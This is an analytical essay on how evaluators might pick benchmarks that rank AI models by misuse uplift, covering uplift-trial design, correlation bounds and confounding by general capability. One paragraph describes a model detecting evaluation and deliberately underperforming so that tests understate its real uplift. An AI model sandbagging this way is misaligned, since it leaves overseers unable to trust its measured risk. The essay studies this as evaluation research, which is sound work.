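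The survey questions were about access to models as a whole, so the answers can't rank individual models. Forecasters could rank them, but they would presumably look at benchmark scores to do so. METR thinks most experts had overestimated the risk by judging it from benchmark results alone. A ranking from forecasts might therefore agree with a benchmark mainly because the forecasters had relied on its scores.

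### One arm for each model

Neither the laboratory trial nor the question trial can supply a reference ranking, because each pooled its models in a single arm. With p_set as the success rate among people who had the whole set and p₀ as the rate among those who had none, the laboratory trial estimates one contrast:

uplift of the set = p_set − p₀

Suppose one benchmark ranks three of the models A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Both orders are compatible with any value of this contrast, so the contrast can't help an evaluator choose between the benchmarks. Adding participants would make the estimate of the contrast more precise but wouldn't produce a ranking.

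Pooling was reasonable for the question these trials were designed to answer, since a real attacker could also use several models. METR also recommends testing models together because it is more efficient, and notes that adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. That is true if participants can use the new model alongside the existing ones, but giving it a separate arm requires recruiting more people.

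Usage logs don't solve the problem either. They record which models each participant used, but participants chose the models themselves. If the most able participants preferred model A, A's users would do best even if A helped no more than B.

To rank m models, an evaluator needs m success rates, and therefore m arms with random assignment. A control group is unnecessary if only the order matters, because all the arms share the same p₀. The number of people required in each arm to tell success rates p₁ and p₂ apart is approximately

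n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real difference four times out of five. Suppose one model would let 5% of novices complete the workflow and another 10%. Then

n = 2.80² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 430

Comparing the two models takes about 860 people, more than five times as many as the whole laboratory trial, and ranking ten models would take 4,300. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, ranking ten models would cost more than $50 million. METR says most of the costs were fixed, so the real figure would be lower, but the study would still need to recruit 4,300 novices for eight weeks each.

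A trial can be large enough to detect dangerous uplift but much too small to rank models. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend planning for 95% power to detect the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a ratio of 5 as an example. By the same formula, detecting an increase in success rate from 5% to 25% at that power takes only about 76 people per arm. A trial of that size would not distinguish between two models that both raise the success rate to around 25%.

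Evaluators would need fewer participants if they chose an easier outcome. Distinguishing the cell culture success rates of 55% and 69% takes about 185 people per arm. But as Active Site acknowledges, success at one task is further from the target than success at the whole workflow.

An evaluator could also have each person use several models in turn. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with their ten participants from outside science, who alternated between tasks with models and tasks without them. This design removes differences between people from the comparison, so an evaluator could rank several models on written questions with far fewer participants. It would work badly in a laboratory, because someone who has learned to grow cells with one model's help still has that skill when they switch to the next. The design is therefore best suited to written tasks, which least resemble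 physical misuse.

### The per-model figures so far

A few trials by developers report results for individual models. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, four of which give no uplift figure. Two others, of earlier models, found uplift ratios of 0.94 for teams planning biological attacks and 1.15 for research tasks related to biological threats. Neither result was statistically significant. The remaining three come from Anthropic, and two of these compare three models each.

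The most useful later trial for this purpose is in the Mythos Preview system card. The trial used written virus protocols and had separate arms for different models. It reports critical errors instead of uplift ratios, so fewer errors indicate a more dangerous model. The table combines these figures with those Vaccaro and colleagues collected.

| Model | Uplift on weapons acquisition plans | Uplift on reconstructing a virus | Mean critical errors in a virus protocol (of 18) |
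|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.5 (2.1 in an earlier trial) | 1.32 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | 1.97 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 4.3 |

No column has more than three models, so each gives at most three pairs to compare. The first two columns both include Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and their order is the same in both. Combining these columns would give a ranking of four models, but that would require assuming that writing an acquisition plan and reconstructing a virus measure the same kind of uplift.

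The two figures for Sonnet 3.7 show the risk of comparing models across trials. Sonnet 3.7 ranks below Sonnet 4 with its later value of 1.5, but would rank above it with its earlier value of 2.1. Only the later trial tested both models, so its order is the one to use, though neither model's uplift was statistically significant in that trial. Within each of the first two columns, no older model ranks above a newer one, so any benchmark on which newer models score higher would match those orders, whatever its subject.

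The last column doesn't follow release order, because people using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group came from an earlier trial and could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three. In the only comparison under similar conditions, the 12 people using Mythos Preview made fewer errors than the 10 using Opus 4.6.

Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 on VCT (0.57 to 0.48) and on both long-form virology tasks (0.81 to 0.79 and 0.94 to 0.91). All three candidates therefore rank this one pair the same way as the reference, each with a τ of 1, so the selection rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

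Later evidence hasn't filled the gap. The human exercises in the Mythos 5 card include six two-person teams designing a defense against a crop disease and five three-person teams planning an attack, but all the teams in each exercise used the same model. Active Site intends to repeat its laboratory trial but doesn't appear to have published a repeat. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still discussed greater uplift as something future studies could find.

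### What a stand-in can guarantee

Suppose an evaluator had a full reference ranking and found a proxy that agreed well with it. The proxy's agreement with the target would then depend on two correlations across models: a, between the proxy and the reference, and b, between the reference and the target.

Rescale the proxy P, the reference R and the target T so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then P and T can each be split into a part that R predicts and a remainder that is uncorrelated with R:

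P = aR + √(1 − a²) e

T = bR + √(1 − b²) f

The remainders e and f also have a variance of 1. Multiplying the two equations and averaging over models gives

corr(P, T) = ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) × corr(e, f)

A correlation can't be lower than −1, so the proxy and the target must correlate at least at

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

| a = b | Lowest possible correlation of proxy and target | Correlation if e and f are unrelated |
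|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

If a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the reference, and the reference has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, the correlation between proxy and target could be as low as 0.28. If both correlations are 0.7, it could be slightly negative. For positive correlations a and b, the proxy is guaranteed to correlate positively with the target only when a² + b² > 1. The same bound applies to Spearman's rho, since it is a correlation of ranks.

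Kendall's tau has a simpler bound. If the proxy and the target order a pair of models differently, then the reference must disagree with one of them about that pair. The proxy can therefore misorder at most as many pairs as the two links misorder together, and, without ties,

τ(P, T) ≥ τ(P, R) + τ(R, T) − 1

A panel of six models has 15 pairs. If the proxy and the reference order 3 of those pairs differently, and the reference and the target also order 3 differently, each τ is 0.6. The proxy and the target then differ on at most 6 pairs, so the τ between them is at least 0.2. If both τs are 0.7, that minimum rises to 0.4. This looks better than the minimum for two ρs of 0.7, but a τ of 0.7 usually means closer agreement than a ρ of 0.7.

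An evaluator can calculate a but not b, because b involves the target. Vaccaro and colleagues propose an indirect check on the safe tasks used in uplift studies. Before extending results from a safe task to a dangerous one, researchers would show that uplift on the safe task predicts uplift on other tasks of a specified similarity, for example with an R² above 0.25 on data not used to fit the prediction. This implies a correlation of at least 0.5. Even if b were 0.5 for the dangerous task itself, a would have to exceed 0.87 to guarantee that the proxy rises with the target. In the worked example in their appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which would raise the threshold for a to 0.97.

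The appendix also calculates its correlation across pairs of tasks, which is a different quantity from b. That correlation measures whether the safe tasks with the most uplift are paired with the dangerous tasks with the most uplift, and all of the data for it could come from a single model. To support a ranking, researchers would have to compare uplift on one safe task and one closely related task across many models, which again requires an arm for each model.

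For now, the main evidence about b is opinion. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without them. The median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Most forecasters also expected success at the trial's tasks to correlate strongly with the ability to construct an influenza virus. So they think such a trial is informative about real danger, but nobody asked them whether it would rank individual models correctly.

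The worst case in the bound is unlikely, because whatever raises the proxy without raising the reference would have to lower the target by a matching amount. If e and f are unrelated, the correlation is ab, or 0.49 when both links are 0.7. They could also be positively related, for example if some models have broad abilities that a skilled attacker would use but novices in a trial do not. The proxy might then follow the target more closely than the reference does. An evaluator can estimate e from the panel, but estimating f would require values of the target.

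## How a shared hidden factor can produce the agreement

The selection rule would not be safe even with a perfect reference measure. A benchmark may rank a panel of models much as the target does because it measures the skills that make a model dangerous, or because some other property of the models raises their scores on both. The second premise is that the agreement reflects more than such a *hidden factor*. The most common hidden factor is *general capability*, the broad ability that raises a model's scores on most benchmarks.

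### The causal diagram

Write T for the target, g for general capability, and h for a risk-specific skill, such as troubleshooting virology work, that general capability doesn't account for. Suppose there are two candidate proxies, S₁ and S₂. With arrows pointing from causes to effects, the diagram is

S₁ ← g → T ← h → S₂

General capability raises both S₁ and T, and the risk-specific skill raises both T and S₂. Neither benchmark has a direct causal link to the target, so if a developer trained a model to do better on S₁'s questions and changed nothing else, T would not change.

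S₁ would therefore follow T across models even if S₁ had nothing to do with biology. S₂ also agrees with T because of a common cause, so premise 2 can't simply rule out common causes. The trouble with g is that evaluators already have dozens of measures of it, and that two models with similar g can differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

### The same two tests on two panels

A small example shows how much the choice of panel matters. Let

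T = g + h

S₁ = g + e₁

S₂ = h + e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are noise. All the parts are independent, h has a variance of 1, and each noise term has a variance of 0.25. The variance of g depends on which models the evaluator includes. Let it be 4 on a wide panel that runs from small, old models to the newest ones, and 0.25 among frontier models of similar ability.

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. On the wide panel, S₁ and T share only g, so their covariance is 4. T has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and S₁ has a variance of 4.25, which gives

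corr(S₁, T) = 4 / √(5 × 4.25) = 0.87

S₂ and T share only h, so

corr(S₂, T) = 1 / √(5 × 1.25) = 0.40

Among the frontier models, the same calculation gives 0.25 / √(1.25 × 0.5) = 0.32 for S₁ and 1 / √(1.25 × 1.25) = 0.80 for S₂.

If the quantities are normally distributed, these correlations r convert into the coefficients the rule uses. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the standard result that the expected Kendall's tau is (2/π)·arcsin(r).

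| | Wide panel: r | τ | Pairs in the right order | Frontier panel: r | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.87 | 0.67 | 83% | 0.32 | 0.20 | 60% |
| S₂ | 0.40 | 0.26 | 63% | 0.80 | 0.59 | 80% |

The rule selects S₁ on the wide panel and S₂ on the frontier panel, although neither test has changed. The selection switches at the point where g and h have equal variance. When g has the larger variance, most of the differences in T come from general capability, so the rule selects a good measure of general capability.

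An evaluator who has reference values for only a few frontier models may want to add older models to the panel, but this favors S₁. Suppose the panel has five frontier models and five older ones, and every older model is less dangerous than every frontier model. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain one model from each group. A test that separated the two groups but ordered the models within each group at random would get about 35 pairs right, for a τ of 0.56. It would be useless for comparing the frontier models with each other.

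In practice, measured agreement shifts with the panel of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), one safety score had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, on the first nine models and 0.16 on twenty.

### Adjusting for capability

*Partial correlation* is the usual way to check whether a third quantity explains an agreement. The evaluator fits a line that predicts the proxy from g and keeps the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. The evaluator then does the same for the target and correlates the two sets of residuals.

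In the example, removing g from T leaves h, and removing g from S₁ leaves only the noise e₁. h and e₁ are uncorrelated, so the partial correlation of S₁ with T is 0. S₂ doesn't contain g, so it remains h + e₂, and its partial correlation with T is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89.

There is a shortcut that needs only the three ordinary correlations:

r(S,T | g) = (r(S,T) − r(S,g) × r(T,g)) / √((1 − r(S,g)²)(1 − r(T,g)²))

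On the wide panel, g has a correlation of 0.97 with S₁ and 0.89 with T. The product of these is 0.87, which equals the correlation between S₁ and T, so the numerator is 0. For S₂ the formula gives 0.40/√(1 − 0.80) = 0.89. The frontier panel gives the same two values, 0 and 0.89, because the adjustment removes g however much it varies, and this stability is the method's main attraction.

One practical problem is that the formula doesn't work well with Kendall's tau. Putting the three taus for S₁ into it gives 0.19 instead of 0, which could be mistaken for a weak but real link to the target. With Spearman's rho, the result is below 0.01. An evaluator who has only taus could convert each one to an ordinary correlation with r = sin(πτ/2) before using the formula, if a normal distribution is a reasonable assumption.

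The more serious problem is that nobody observes g, so evaluators would have to substitute an index, such as the average score on many general benchmarks. Suppose the index equals g plus noise with a variance of 1. On the wide panel, it has a correlation of 0.89 with g. After adjusting for the index, S₁ still has a partial correlation of 0.58 with T, not far below the 0.67 for S₂. If the index's correlation with g were below about 0.87, S₁ would again rank above S₂. A proxy that still correlates with T after adjustment for a rough index may therefore measure nothing but general capability.

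### The case against adjusting

One objection to removing g is that general capability does cause uplift. A model that reasons better, makes fewer mistakes and follows a long conversation is more useful for most purposes, including harmful ones. The equation T = g + h reflects this. On the wide panel, g accounts for four fifths of the variance in T, so an evaluator who removes g removes most of the variation in the target.

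A third candidate shows the downside. Let S₃ = g + h + e₃, where the noise e₃ has variance 0.25, as before. S₃ measures the target directly with only slight noise, so it is about as good a proxy as an evaluator could expect.

| Wide panel | Correlation with T | Correlation with g | Partial correlation with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0 |
| S₂ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.89 |
| S₃ | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

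Partial correlation can't distinguish S₃ from S₂, because both leave the same remainder, h plus noise. But S₃ is far better on the wide panel and also better among frontier models (0.91 versus 0.80). An evaluator who chose by partial correlation alone could end up with S₂, which would rank a weak model with some virology knowledge above a much stronger model with slightly less of it.

Whether to adjust depends on what the proxy is for. Suppose a regulator wants to sort hundreds of models of all sizes and pick some for closer study. If new models come from the same population as the panel, S₁ will still order about 83% of pairs correctly, and for this purpose it doesn't matter that it does so through g.

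Among frontier models, g hardly varies and S₁ orders only 60% of pairs correctly, little better than chance. Comparisons among these models also matter most for decisions about safeguards.

Agreement produced by a shared cause is also unreliable when models have different safeguards. If one of two copies of a model has a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, S₁ gives both copies the same score because their general capability is the same, but the filtered copy helps an attacker less. If developers put their strongest filters on their most capable models, uplift could fall as g rises, and S₁ would rank those models in reverse order of uplift. Other deliberate changes to a model can cause the same problem.

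It would be sensible to report the raw and partial correlations side by side, along with the agreement among models of similar capability. Calculating that agreement only requires an index of g accurate enough to group the models. In the example, it would have revealed the weakness of S₁ without penalizing S₃.

### When a confounded score still gives the right order

There is also a positive result for proxies that work through a hidden factor. In *Causal Scoring*, Fernández-Loría and Loría (2022) ask when a score can guide decisions about a causal effect even though it estimates that effect badly. They distinguish scores that equal the effect, scores that put cases in the same order as their effects, and scores that only sort cases into high and low groups at some cutoff. A score that gets the order right can also sort cases correctly at any effect cutoff, if someone can find the matching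 cutoff on the score.

Their main examples come from advertising, where a company wants to show an ad to the people whose behavior it will change most. Experiments that measure this for each type of customer are expensive, so companies often rank customers by how likely they are to buy anyway. That isn't a causal effect at all, but it can produce the right order under three conditions. All of them involve a hidden quantity, here a customer's underlying interest in the product:

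- *Full latent moderation*: what the company knows about customers is related to the ad's effect only through their interest.
- *Full latent mediation*: the same information is related to the score only through their interest.
- *Latent monotonicity*: as interest rises, the score and the effect move in the same direction.

Let μ be a customer's expected interest, and assume that the unpredictable part of interest has the same distribution for everyone. Under the first two conditions, the score and the effect then depend only on μ. If both increase with μ, a customer with a higher μ has both a higher score and a larger effect, so the two rankings are identical, even if every score is ten times the actual effect.

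Monotonicity is easy to break in advertising. In a logistic model of choice where an ad adds 0.5 to interest, the ad raises a 5% chance of buying by about 3 percentage points, a 44% chance by about 12, and an 88% chance by only about 4, since most people in the last group would have bought anyway. Ranking people by their chance of buying therefore works if nearly everyone is unlikely to buy, as is common with online ads, but fails if customers range from unlikely to very likely to buy. Fernández-Loría and Loría found in a large advertising experiment that some scores of this kind ranked people as well as or better than a causal model trained on millions of cases. The evidence they cite from customer retention is mixed, because the customers most likely to leave aren't always the ones an offer would persuade to stay.

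For misuse uplift, the cases would be models instead of customers, and the hidden quantity would be general capability. The hump in the advertising example is less of a worry here, because uplift always rises with the success rate when the people and the task stay the same. Monotonicity would still fail if more capable models also refused more requests.

Full latent moderation is the hardest condition to meet, since it requires models to differ in uplift only because they differ in general capability. In the worked example, h violates it. Fernández-Loría and Loría consider a similar violation, in which customers also differ in how strongly the ad affects them. They conclude that the order may stay roughly the same if this second factor varies little compared with the main one, or if the two are strongly positively correlated. In the worked example, the standard deviation of h is half that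 of g on the wide panel, where S₁ does well, and twice that of g on the frontier panel, where S₁ does badly.

They also prove that a biased score can rank cases better than an unbiased estimate of the effect. If the bias grows with the effect, it pushes the scores further apart, so random error reverses fewer pairs. A related trade-off matters for uplift trials, which are unbiased in principle but noisy. On the wide panel, a direct measurement of T would need a noise variance below about 1.6 to match T more closely than S₁ does. Among the frontier models, it would match T more closely than S₁ even with a noise variance of 11. A cheap capability benchmark may thus order a broad set of models better than a small human trial could, but order the frontier models worse.

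The scores alone cannot confirm any of the three conditions. Fernández-Loría and Loría suggest using theory to judge the conditions in each setting, and checking the ranking against a small amount of experimental data if any exists. For uplift, that check means going back to a reference measure.

### Comparing agreement with an unwanted quantity

A proxy that only tracks capability should agree with a capability index at least as well as it agrees with anything related to misuse. In psychology, *discriminant validity* is evidence that a measure agrees more with measures of its own target than with measures of other things. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns this idea into a statistical test for cases where nobody can observe the true target.

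The test needs one or more acceptable stand-ins for the target, which Coston calls permissible proxies, and one impermissible proxy, a quantity the algorithm should not be predicting. One of Coston's examples is an algorithm for law school admissions. Success in law school is hard to define, so the permissible proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The impermissible proxies are race and gender.

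The procedure with several permissible proxies has four steps:

1. Recalibrate the algorithm's score separately for each outcome, using data set aside for the purpose, so that it gives the best probabilities it can for that outcome.
2. For each person, calculate the error of each prediction.
3. Rank the errors within each person and average the rank of the impermissible proxy's error over everyone.
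4. Shuffle the outcome labels within each person many times, and see how often chance alone gives an average rank as high as the real one.

The test starts from the assumption that the algorithm predicts the impermissible quantity at least as well as a permissible one, and the algorithm passes only if the data reject this assumption. A pass is therefore evidence against one specific fault, but a failure is inconclusive because the fault may be real or the sample may be too small to rule it out.

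Coston trained a simple model on admission test scores and college grades to predict first-year law school grades. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race, which was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91% of people. A second model, trained to hide race, also failed, even though its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with the measures of success (0.14 to 0.21). Its raw scores were far from the race variable, but recalibrating them could still recover information about race. This is Coston's main reason for distrusting a plain comparison of correlations, which also has no defined error rate.

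The result for race may be partly due to imbalanced data, since about 93% of the people in the dataset were coded as white. Race would look well predicted even if the score carried no information about it, because the average log loss (a standard measure of error) after calibration would be only about 0.25. The equivalent loss would be 0.69 for an outcome that splits people evenly, such as above-median grades. The conclusion probably still holds for the simple model, because a measure less sensitive to imbalance also supports it. The model had an 89% chance of scoring a random white applicant above a random nonwhite one, while the equivalent figures for the measures of success were 63% to 76%.

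To apply the idea to misuse uplift, an evaluator would treat general capability as the impermissible quantity and reference measures as the permissible ones. Coston's procedure is for yes-or-no outcomes, so the evaluator would have to adapt it to rankings, which would also remove the problem of lopsided outcomes. In the worked example, S₁ fails on the wide panel because it correlates more with g (0.97) than with T (0.87). S₂ passes, and so does S₃, which has a correlation of 0.87 with g but 0.98 with T. Coston intentionally accepts some agreement with an impermissible quantity if the true target is itself related to it. Comparing the correlations therefore avoids the main fault of partial correlation, which is that it penalizes a proxy for measuring the part of the target that comes from capability.

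But the evaluator can't measure T directly and has only a reference measure. Suppose the reference is T plus noise. Once the noise variance exceeds 1.25 on the wide panel, even S₃, an excellent proxy, fails because it agrees better with g than with the reference. Above that same variance, the reference follows T less closely than g does. Coston's method assumes that the permissible proxies are better guides to the target than the impermissible one, and a small uplift trial may not meet that assumption on a wide panel. Among the frontier models the limit is a noise variance of 5, so the comparison is safer there, if the panel has enough such models for a meaningful result.

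### Hidden factors besides capability

Newer models tend to be more capable, but release date can also make two rankings agree in other ways. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) describes calendar time as a prominent confounder in studies that compare public models. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better designs might explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resemble benchmark tasks. Benchmark scores can therefore rise over time partly because models have trained on similar tasks, while uplift rises for unrelated reasons, and the two rankings will match. Release date requires no testing, so evaluators can easily use it as an impermissible proxy.

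**Developer.** Models from the same developer often share training data, methods and policies on what to refuse. If one company's models refuse many biology questions, they may score low on a benchmark and also give less help to participants in a trial. In a panel with several models from each of a few companies, the agreement would then mostly reflect differences between the companies, and would be of little use for identifying which of one company's models is the most dangerous. König and colleagues also warn that the effect of a training choice can differ between model families, and that pooling the families averages over those differences.

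**Question format.** Some models are better than others at multiple-choice questions, at producing answers in a required layout, or at writing the long, complete responses that graders reward. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of automated safety tests for small language models, found that the design of each test suite heavily influences how far capability and safety are confounded in its results. Format causes the most trouble when the proxy and the reference share it. If both consist of written questions, skill at written answers raises scores on both, but it may not help someone at a laboratory bench. Unlike general capability, which contributes to the target, a format effect can inflate the agreement between proxy and reference without making either a better measure of real misuse.

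A model may detect that it is being evaluated and behave more cautiously, or deliberately do worse. If it does so on both the benchmark and the reference task, it will rank low on both, and the two measures will agree. An attacker's request may contain none of the cues that the model used to recognize the tests, so its real uplift could be much higher. Adding more tests would not help if the model recognized them too.

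Adjusting for these factors requires measuring them, and often nobody outside the developer can. König and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose their training data, and that observational data alone can't be used to test the assumption that no confounding remains. They describe a workaround by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who gave every model they compared the same extra training on the test's type of task. This evens out differences in how much earlier training the models had on such tasks, but it also changes what the test measures, from what a model can do to how well it adapts to the test.

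### Correlation without a common cause

The discussion so far has treated g as a real property that underlies the scores. In a rival account, abilities correlate because improving one improves others. A model that reads technical papers well can pick up laboratory methods, and one that writes good code can analyze biological data. "General capability" would then be a convenient name for the average of these abilities. Either account could explain why capability benchmarks consistently agree in how they rank models, as *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found for benchmarks meant to test the same concept.

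A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Discovery*, explains how partial correlation should separate the two accounts. If a single factor causes all the scores, then any two of them become independent once that factor is held fixed. In a network of skills, directly linked skills stay correlated even after controlling for all the others. To look for such links, researchers compute the covariance matrix Σ of all the scores, invert it to get Θ = Σ⁻¹, and calculate the partial correlation of scores j and k given all the rest:

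ρ(j,k | rest) = −Θⱼₖ / √(Θⱼⱼ Θₖₖ)

A value of 0 means that there is no direct link, at least for normally distributed scores.

The two accounts can be hard to tell apart in practice, because researchers can hold only the observed scores fixed, not the factor itself. Suppose ten benchmarks all have the form of S₁, each equal to g plus its own noise. On the wide panel, every pair has an ordinary correlation of 0.94 and a partial correlation, given the other eight, of 0.11. Because the partial correlations are small but not 0, a network with weak links between all ten benchmarks fits the data exactly as well as the single factor. Conversely, a network with one dominant pattern of links can look almost the same as a single factor. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter recommends choosing between the accounts by simplicity, predictions on new data and knowledge of the tasks.

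The difference matters most when an evaluator interprets an adjustment for general capability. If general capability is a common cause, the part of a proxy that it explains carries no separate information about misuse. If skills support one another directly, the average includes some of the abilities that make a model useful to an attacker, such as reading technical papers, so removing the average also removes part of what lets the model help.

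## What comparisons across real models have found

The second premise is that a proxy's agreement with the reference must reflect more than a hidden factor. Nobody has tested this for misuse uplift, but several groups have run dozens of models on many benchmarks and compared the rankings. Many of their methods come from psychology, which pairs discriminant validity with *convergent validity*, evidence that measures of the same thing agree. A proxy needs both, because tests that all measured general capability would also agree closely with one another.

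### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. To see which safety benchmarks would allow this, they gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, common sense and other subjects.

They first rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which gave a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the columns, PC₁, along which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is its weighted total:

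capability scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This capability score accounted for 71% of the variance across the 12 benchmarks. Ren and colleagues then computed Spearman's rho between it and each safety benchmark, orienting every safety benchmark so that higher means safer. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
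|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough context | Answering correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
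| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict from a benchmark's description whether it would track capability. One half of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, correlated positively with capability and the other negatively. The scoring formula also mattered. Of two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with plain accuracy across language models, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

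They describe the results for MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy as low correlations. That makes sense for their purpose, since a developer can't pass off capability as safety on a test where more capable models do worse. For someone choosing a proxy, however, a correlation of −0.67 is as strong as one of 0.67. If the sycophancy scores are reversed so that higher means more danger, the benchmark ranks models about as a typical capability benchmark does.

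Their purpose also differs from the evaluator's in that they wanted safety measures that are separate from capability. Uplift depends partly on capability, so a high correlation with capability doesn't disqualify a proxy. They also point out that a benchmark's quality can't be judged from a low correlation. Their panel covered a wide range, from a model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the larger open models of the time, so the same correlations would probably be weaker among frontier models.

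### Tests with the same label

If general capability dominates, a benchmark's subject should have little effect on how it ranks models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models from 31 families. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, with four capability concepts (such as reasoning and knowledge) and seven safety concepts (such as refusal, bias and privacy).

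They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. Four barely separated the best models from the middling ones. The other four mostly measured whether models gave answers in the expected format. The instructions for one of these were to reply with a single word, but 52 of its questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

For the remaining 48, they computed Spearman's rho for every pair of benchmarks and averaged the results within and between concepts. Three findings are relevant to choosing a proxy.

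Capability benchmarks ranked models similarly even when they measured different concepts. Excluding summarization, the average correlation between two benchmarks for the same capability concept was no higher than between benchmarks for different concepts (the difference rounded to 0.00). A medical exam and a set of law school puzzles would therefore rank models about as similarly as two knowledge tests would. If an uplift reference behaved like another capability benchmark, ranking agreement would give an evaluator almost no reason to prefer a biology test to a reasoning test as a proxy.

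The average correlation between benchmarks for the same concept was 0.29 lower for safety than for capabilities. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The gap between safety and capabilities was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so the inclusion of older, weaker models doesn't explain it.

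Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and "unsafe behavior" agreed more with capability benchmarks than with other safety benchmarks, although the average margin was only 0.04. The "unsafe behavior" group matters most here because it includes WMDP, the only benchmark in the collection designed as a proxy for weapons-related misuse.

The researchers also compared individual answers, using a model in which each AI system has a hidden trait and each question has a difficulty. They tested how much better they could predict held-out answers on two benchmarks by giving each system a separate trait for each benchmark instead of one shared trait. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a random correct answer has a higher prediction than a random incorrect one.

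| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two for the same capability concept | 0.012 |
| One for unsafe behavior, one for capability (scores reversed) | 0.016 |
| Two for the same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One for refusal, one for over-refusal | 0.062 |

One shared trait thus predicts answers on both the unsafe-behavior and capability benchmarks almost as well as on two capability benchmarks. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of the premise on an actual misuse proxy, and it favors general capability as the explanation. However, the result is an average over a group that also includes tests of sycophancy and of attitudes related to advanced AI risks.

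WMDP scores in this study also depend on the researchers' choice to count refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions they used, so it could have scored at most 33%, when random guessing gives 25%. That would rank it among the models with the least hazardous knowledge. The score might be fair if the target is uplift with all safeguards working, but it is badly misleading if the target is what the model could contribute once someone got past its safeguards.

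*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* doesn't adjust for general capability, but suggests that future work remove the first principal component from every benchmark. It also warns that agreement may be weak because a single concept can cover different things, as when two tests of "bias" are each a good measure of a different kind of bias.

### Question format and the case of BBQ

Bias scores can agree because the tests share a format, as well as because they share a subject. In the same study, the design of the test mattered more than the group it covered. Race-bias and gender-bias scores from one benchmark agreed far more closely than gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks, by 0.72 on average.

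The researchers then predicted the correlation between each pair of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format. Sharing a format had a coefficient of 0.28 and sharing a concept 0.14. When they reduced format to two categories, graded by another language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.53 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.06.

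This second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The reasoning and comprehension benchmarks in the analysis all use fixed answers, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a language model as the grader, so two benchmarks with the same format are almost always both about capability or both about refusal. The exception, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench's safety questions, is more informative. It grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal benchmarks.

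Format matters when choosing a proxy for uplift because the less expensive reference measures, such as trials in which novices answer biology questions, resemble benchmarks. An evaluator could check for the effect of format by including a candidate proxy with the same format but an unrelated subject. If a multiple-choice law test agrees with the reference as well as a multiple-choice virology test does, the virology content has not improved the agreement.

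The study made a similar check on BBQ. A typical ambiguous question says that Maria and John both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. To see which explanation fits, the researchers computed

mean |ρ| with reasoning benchmarks − mean |ρ| with other bias benchmarks

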